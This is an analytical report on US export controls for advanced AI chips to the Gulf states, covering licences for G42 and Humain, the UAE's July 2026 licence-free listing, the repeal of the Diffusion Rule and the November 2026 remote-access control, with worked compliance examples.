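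On the same tour, Trump announced $600 billion of Saudi commitments, which included large purchases of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. The main buyer was Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund had just set up. Nvidia said the first phase of its work with Humain would use 18,000 of its GB300 chips. These were commercial agreements, and Nvidia still needed a licence to deliver the chips. The two governments did not sign an AI partnership until November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington.

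### The licences of autumn 2025

The first press reports of licences under the UAE framework came about five months after the framework itself. In October 2025 BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports to the UAE, according to TechInformed, citing Reuters and Bloomberg. The UAE had first committed to invest a matching amount in the United States. These licences were for American companies' projects. G42 had to wait, and The Star could not establish when local companies might get licences or on what terms.

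Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that the company had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under the Biden administration, and that in September the Commerce Department had licensed GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. He said the approval was based on updated and stringent safeguards. Smith did not specify how Microsoft calculated these equivalents. If it used TPP, the September licences covered about 302 million TPP, or the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s.

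On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to the Gulf companies G42 and Humain themselves. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed them to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". This most naturally means 35,000 for each company, although the statement does not include the word "each".

G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor whether they did. The Commerce Department published no further details, such as which customers the companies must turn away, whether a Chinese company may rent any of the computing power, how often American inspectors may visit or what happens after a breach. BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies when the department announced the approvals. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had publicly specified what an approved operator must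 do, including the security standard it must meet and the twice-yearly count of chips.

### Comparing 35,000 GB300s with the old cap

The Diffusion Rule would have capped exports under ordinary licences at 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. How the November approvals compare with that cap depends on what counts as one GB300. Nvidia uses the name for a module that joins one general-purpose processor to two graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the AI calculations. People in the industry also use it for just one of those GPUs. The Commerce Department's phrase "Blackwell chips" suggests the single GPU, since Blackwell is the name of the GPU design.

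Nvidia lists each GPU at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, without the sparsity shortcut. Multiplying by the bit length gives 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP. The 8-bit speed of about 5,000 trillion gives only 40,000 TPP, but BIS counts the highest score. Because the H100 has no 4-bit mode, TPP overstates the newer chip's advantage on calculations that both chips can do.

| What one GB300 means | TPP each | 35,000 of them, in millions of TPP | Multiple of the 790 million cap | H100 equivalents |
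|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, highest score | 60,000 | 2,100 | 2.7 | 133,000 |
| One GPU, 8-bit score only | 40,000 | 1,400 | 1.8 | 88,000 |
| Module with two GPUs, highest score | 120,000 | 4,200 | 5.3 | 265,000 |

The first row is the best estimate. It treats one GB300 as equivalent to 3.8 H100s, which is within the range implied by the reported figures for G42, while the module would be equivalent to 7.6. By any of these counts, one company's approval was larger than the cap for its whole country. It was also about seven times as large as Microsoft's September licences, if Microsoft used the same measure.

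Comparing the November licences with the cap alone overstates the change, because the Diffusion Rule offered large operators another route. A national validated end user could have held 1,582.5 million TPP at the end of 2025 and 2,690.25 million from April 2026. If G42 had passed the vetting, its 2,100 million would have fitted under the April ceiling, so the licences allowed it that amount at most five months earlier than the old rule could have. The reported total of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s would be a much larger departure from the rule, and the November approval covered at most 13 per cent of that total.

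### Diversion and the security conditions

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" after the first reports of the UAE deal. Hawkins and colleagues reported that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would separate completely from China. Critics feared that Chinese companies would obtain the chips or use them through the cloud. Others in government objected to supplying advanced AI to Gulf states with questionable human rights records.

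According to The Star, some officials in the administration itself thought the May accord's security conditions were not detailed enough. They also thought the United States had received too little in return for the increase to 500,000 chips, especially on matters concerning China.

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, answered in UAE Perspectives that the direct involvement of leading American companies would keep the chips safe. He added that his country already operates some of the most sophisticated American weapons and has a civilian nuclear programme under strict safeguards. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who negotiated with Sheikh Tahnoon, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips in the UAE.

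This is a good answer for a data centre that Microsoft runs, because Microsoft controls the accounts and would risk its standing with BIS. It is weaker for the chips that G42 and Humain buy for themselves, where protection depends on conditions that outsiders cannot read. The public evidence of danger is also limited. G42's former Chinese ties are documented, but the critics cited no documented case of G42 or Humain passing controlled chips to China. BIS was also concerned about remote use, and on the day it set the Diffusion Rule aside, it issued guidance warning of the consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models.

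### Investment at home and competition with Huawei

Critics also object that the deals help build AI computing capacity abroad that the United States should have at home. Malay Mail reported that the Gulf could become a third centre of AI computing after the United States and China if all the proposed projects went ahead. Supporters point to the UAE's promise to match its data centres with ones in the United States that are at least as large. Under the draft that Reuters described, G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE.

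The promise answers the fear that Gulf money will draw data centres away from the United States, but only if it funds American projects that would not otherwise be built. A fund could meet its commitment by financing a site in Texas that other investors would have financed anyway, which would add no American capacity. The White House published no timetable or method for checking compliance. Matching investment also does little about a shortage of chips, because until Nvidia makes more, each GPU installed in Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for American sites.

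Sacks thought the greater danger was losing customers to China. "We are no longer the only game in town", he wrote after meeting Sheikh Tahnoon, and he argued that the country that builds its network of partners fastest will win. This was the earlier argument about Huawei, made more urgently. The administration also acted against Huawei directly in May 2025, when it issued guidance on the risks of using the company's Ascend AI chips. A Gulf company that wants to keep its access to American technology has good reason to avoid those chips, as G42 had already decided to do. That helps the United States keep the market, but it also weakens the claim that Washington had to allow large chip exports quickly. After the May framework, the UAE waited about four months for Microsoft's September licences, and G42 waited six for its own. As far as the public record shows, neither turned to Huawei in the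 meantime.

### The stake in World Liberty Financial

The most serious charge concerns the president's own interests. In July 2026, Senator Warren said that "the UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). She meant Sheikh Tahnoon, who also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Warren was objecting to the UAE's new exemption from licences, but her charge applies equally to the earlier deals.

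The Wall Street Journal had reported the purchase at the end of January 2026. The paper said a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to pay $500 million for the stake. World Liberty denied that the deal had anything to do with chips, the White House said there was no conflict of interest, and Trump said he had not known about the investment.

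If the report is right, a foreign official who was seeking American chips became a major business partner of the president's family months before the administration agreed to supply them. That is a conflict of interest whether or not it affected any decision. No public evidence proves the further allegation that the money bought the licences. The order of events is consistent with that allegation, but also with the policy Sacks was openly defending. Humain received an approval of the same size on the same day as G42, and the reported stake gave Humain's Saudi owner no share in World Liberty. This is evidence against the stake being the only reason for the November licences, but it doesn't show whether G42 received easier conditions.

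Case-by-case licensing makes such a suspicion hard to settle. With a published cap or security standard, outsiders could have compared G42's approval with the rule and seen whether officials had made an exception. The 2025 deals left no such standard, and BIS keeps licence applications and conditions confidential.

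## July to December 2026: licence-free access in the UAE and the formal end of the Diffusion Rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS gave the UAE government and ten named companies access to AI chips without a licence. Everyone else in the country still needed one. The UAE also joined country group A:5, but BIS wrote the rule so that this would not lift the licence requirement for the whole country. Some press coverage blurred the difference. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reported that the UAE had gained access to advanced AI technology by becoming the first Arab nation to join the group, which it described as America's most trusted partners.

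### How BIS kept the licence requirement

BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 to A:5. The move would have ended the licence requirement for ordinary buyers of AI chips, because BIS did not enforce that requirement in A:5 countries. It also made more licence exceptions available for many other goods.

BIS therefore kept the requirement by other means, which it explained in its Federal Register notice. For chips in the lower band, it added the UAE by name to the regulation. For the strongest chips, it only had to announce that it would keep enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which was still in the regulations. As a result, from July to November an ordinary buyer in Dubai needed a licence for H100s because of a provision that the administration had disowned 14 months earlier.

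The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user of the chips are on a new list, Supplement No. 8. A distributor in the middle of the transaction does not have to be on it. Some of those listed can also receive military and other sensitive items under a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA).

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other items under STA | Limit |
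|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |

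The exclusion of state-owned corporations matters because the state owns so much of the UAE's economy. The defence ministry can import a cluster of Nvidia chips without applying to BIS, but Abu Dhabi's national oil company, ADNOC, can't. Neither can private Emirati firms or American cloud companies outside the eight. BIS extended the American companies' status to all their subsidiaries but named only one G42 subsidiary. Other G42 subsidiaries therefore probably need their own approval, although BIS did not address the point.

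An unlisted company can apply to be listed by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, has 30 days to decide. The Defense and Energy Departments, which help review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role.

G42 and Core42 have the least secure status, which lasts 270 days. BIS wrote that they will have to apply to keep it if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, but it did not define a US company. Moving their headquarters to the United States might be enough, or BIS might also want American owners. If the status expired, new shipments would need a licence, but the rule does not require the companies to give back chips they already have.

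The investment company MGX is not on the list, so its suppliers must still apply for licences. BIS said it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for chips and servers in the UAE, but it can still refuse them.

Supplement No. 8 sets no limit on quantity, so G42, which was limited to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s in November 2025, could now order any number. Conditions normally come with a licence, so chips that arrive without one presumably have none, unless G42 accepted conditions in a separate agreement. BIS published no security standard for the companies on the list.

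### BIS's reasons and Senator Warren's objection

BIS justified the change mainly by the UAE's value as an ally. It cited decades of joint work against Iran and its proxies, including Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It also cited the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, which Freifeld identified as the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. BIS added that the UAE was the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and had more than $1 trillion of direct investment in the United States.

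BIS gave a shorter argument about diversion. It described the UAE as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and pointed out that an American export control officer stationed there works with local authorities. These points are relevant to smuggling, which a customs service can catch at a port, but less so to a Chinese company that rents chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet.

Senator Warren based her objection on Sheikh Tahnoon's reported stake in World Liberty Financial. Her charge had a more specific target in the rule than in the 2025 deals, because BIS named two companies he chairs, G42 and MGX. BIS's reasons explain why Washington would favour the UAE, but not why BIS listed G42 or made a promise to MGX. BIS did not describe either company's record on compliance. There is an innocent explanation for listing G42, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus. It is harder to find a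 reason for the promise to MGX in anything BIS published.

BIS expected the rule to reduce licence applications for all kinds of goods by about 50 a year. That figure is a poor guide to the rule's effect on chip exports, because a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### The formal end of the Diffusion Rule

BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after promising to. It did so through an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, with public comment open until 19 January 2027. Most of the new rule concerns remote access to chips. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation.

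Treasury and Commerce were in open dispute at the time. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

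The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, from an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), lists four other removals: the national caps, the small-order exception, the exception for tier 1 companies and the validated end user programme for data centres. The last of these predated the Diffusion Rule. If it is gone completely, Gulf operators can no longer use it to avoid applying for a licence for each shipment, and only the UAE has a replacement.

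BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One is a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which helps companies move chips between the firms that make and package them and has little to do with Gulf data centres. The other, more important part extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination in the world. Without that extension, a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a country outside the D groups, which has included the UAE since July, could have fallen outside the EAR.

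BIS again based the licence requirement on country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which brought the written regulation into line with what it was already enforcing. Nothing changed in practice for a buyer in Riyadh or Kuwait City, because BIS had never stopped enforcing the requirement there.

The UAE's position is less clear. It had left D:4, and the worldwide provision that covered its strongest chips was gone. BIS could therefore keep the July arrangement only by naming the UAE in the new text, as it had already done for the lower band. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the new country controls as coming "in addition to the current license requirements", which suggests that unlisted buyers in the UAE still need a licence.

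Those new controls cover Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a higher than normal risk of diversion. They filled the gap that the 2023 rule had left in Southeast Asia. The absence of Gulf states from the list is weak evidence that BIS thought the Gulf safe, because five of the six were already under the requirement and the UAE had its own arrangement.

Companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence for chips going to the five new countries, provided the exporter files reports, but no equivalent exemption exists for the D:4 countries. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence but needs one in Saudi Arabia or Qatar, even though BIS described Malaysia as the riskier kind of destination.

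A smaller change affects Gulf companies that design chips. Factories that make advanced processors must presume that a design is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer is approved or there is evidence to the contrary. BIS gave designers in countries under the licence requirement fewer ways to overcome that presumption, and this would apply to a start-up in Riyadh.

### The control on remote access

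Until November 2026, American export law generally let data centres rent out chips to customers who could not have bought them. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS restricted the practice mainly through licence conditions, which it gave up in July for the companies in Supplement No. 8. For about four months, therefore, no published rule stopped G42 from importing chips without a licence and renting them to an ordinary commercial customer from China. There is no public evidence that G42 did so.

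The new control applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

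The threshold equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758), but only 200 of the newer GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which have a TPP of 60,000 each. Three of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks would exceed it. G42's November 2025 approval covered 175 times as many GPUs as the threshold.

BIS also tried to block some obvious ways round the threshold. The rule adds together the computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as one system. The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If an operator that began with only Emirati customers later takes on a large Chinese one, the operator must get a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export. A company also cannot avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign product with little American content, although the EAR allow this for many other goods.

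BIS will review applications case by case, a milder policy than the presumption of denial it adopted in 2023 for Chinese-headquartered companies that wanted to buy the chips themselves. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considered them less dangerous.

Supporters of such a control had argued that restricting chip shipments made little sense if China could rent the same chips. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, called the cloud "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, and the House passed his bill to cover remote access. The Megaspeed case lends some support to this argument, although it concerned Southeast Asia and the investigation had not ended. The recommender exemption will be difficult to enforce because the same GPUs can train a shopping recommender one week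 and a large language model the next, and the operator would have to know which one its customer was training.

Operators can reasonably complain about the timing. Those whose data centres were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Some of them will have relied on BIS's own 2009 opinion. Morrison Foerster called the agency's claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "contestable".

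### A Gulf operator with a customer from Shenzhen

The 2023 headquarters test did not cover an Emirati company that rented H100s in Dubai to a company in Shenzhen. Under the November rule, whether such a company is covered depends first on how many H100s it rents out.

If the customer rents 700 H100s, the total is 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold, so the remote-access control does not require a licence. At 800 H100s, or 12.7 million TPP, it does. A licence is still required if the 800 are split between linked sites in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Two unrelated Chinese customers renting 400 each would probably also be counted together, because the threshold applies to the data centre's total supply to such companies. This is an inference, and operators may want BIS to clarify it.

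Renting through the customer's subsidiary in Dubai would not change the result, because the ultimate parent is still in Shenzhen. If a broker in Singapore rented the 800 chips and passed the computing time on to Shenzhen, that would be indirect access. The Emirati operator would have to find out who was behind the broker, and BIS expects data centres to check their customers' ownership.

If the operator is on Supplement No. 8, its supplier can ship chips for the operator's other customers without a licence, but the listing almost certainly does not help with the Shenzhen contract. BIS wrote in July that approval under the supplement "does not overcome" the licence requirements in part 744 of the EAR, which depend on who uses an item and for what. Four months later it put the remote-access control in that part, as section 744.24. BIS did not explicitly apply the July warning to the new control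 in either document, so this conclusion is an inference, but the two rules are hard to read any other way. Microsoft or Amazon would be in the same position as G42 in Abu Dhabi.

A second possible obstacle is that the July exemption requires every end user of the chips to be on the list, and the Shenzhen company is not. If a cloud customer counts as an end user, the exemption fails for any number of chips, even 50. That reading is probably wrong, because it would also stop G42 from serving a bank in Dubai with chips imported under the exemption, making the exemption nearly useless to a cloud provider. It also fits badly with BIS's old view that renting out computing power is not an export. The text of the rule does not settle the matter.

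An operator in Riyadh has no list to rely on. Its supplier needs a licence whoever the customers are, because Saudi Arabia is in D:4, and a large Chinese customer also triggers the end-use requirement. BIS could presumably consider both requirements in one application. If the operator received its chips under an earlier licence, it must also follow any conditions on that licence, which may bar Chinese customers below the 12 million threshold too.

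G42 has particular reason to be careful because its licence-free status expires seven weeks after the deadline for existing Chinese contracts, and BIS considers an applicant's compliance record when deciding on some of the privileges in Supplement No. 8. BIS also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. The UAE has more to lose from a downgrade than its neighbours because it has just gained A:5 status.

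### The six Gulf states in December 2026

BIS changed only the UAE's country group in July and announced no change for the other five Gulf states in November. The table therefore keeps their D:4 status from 2023. Its last column covers licences that the US government or a recipient has made public since November 2025. The latest publicly known approval for Saudi Arabia is Humain's, from November 2025, and none is publicly known for Qatar. A company in either country may have received chips under an unannounced licence.

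| Country | Country group | Do the strongest AI chips need a licence? | Licences publicly known since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | D:4 | Yes | None |
| Kuwait | D:4 | Yes | None |
| Oman | D:4 | Yes | None |
| Qatar | D:4 | Yes | None |
| Saudi Arabia | D:4 | Yes | Humain, up to 35,000 GB300s (19 November 2025) |
| UAE | A:5 | Yes, except for recipients in Supplement No. 8 (after 19 November 2026, by inference) | G42, up to 35,000 GB300s (19 November 2025); licence-free since 10 July 2026 |
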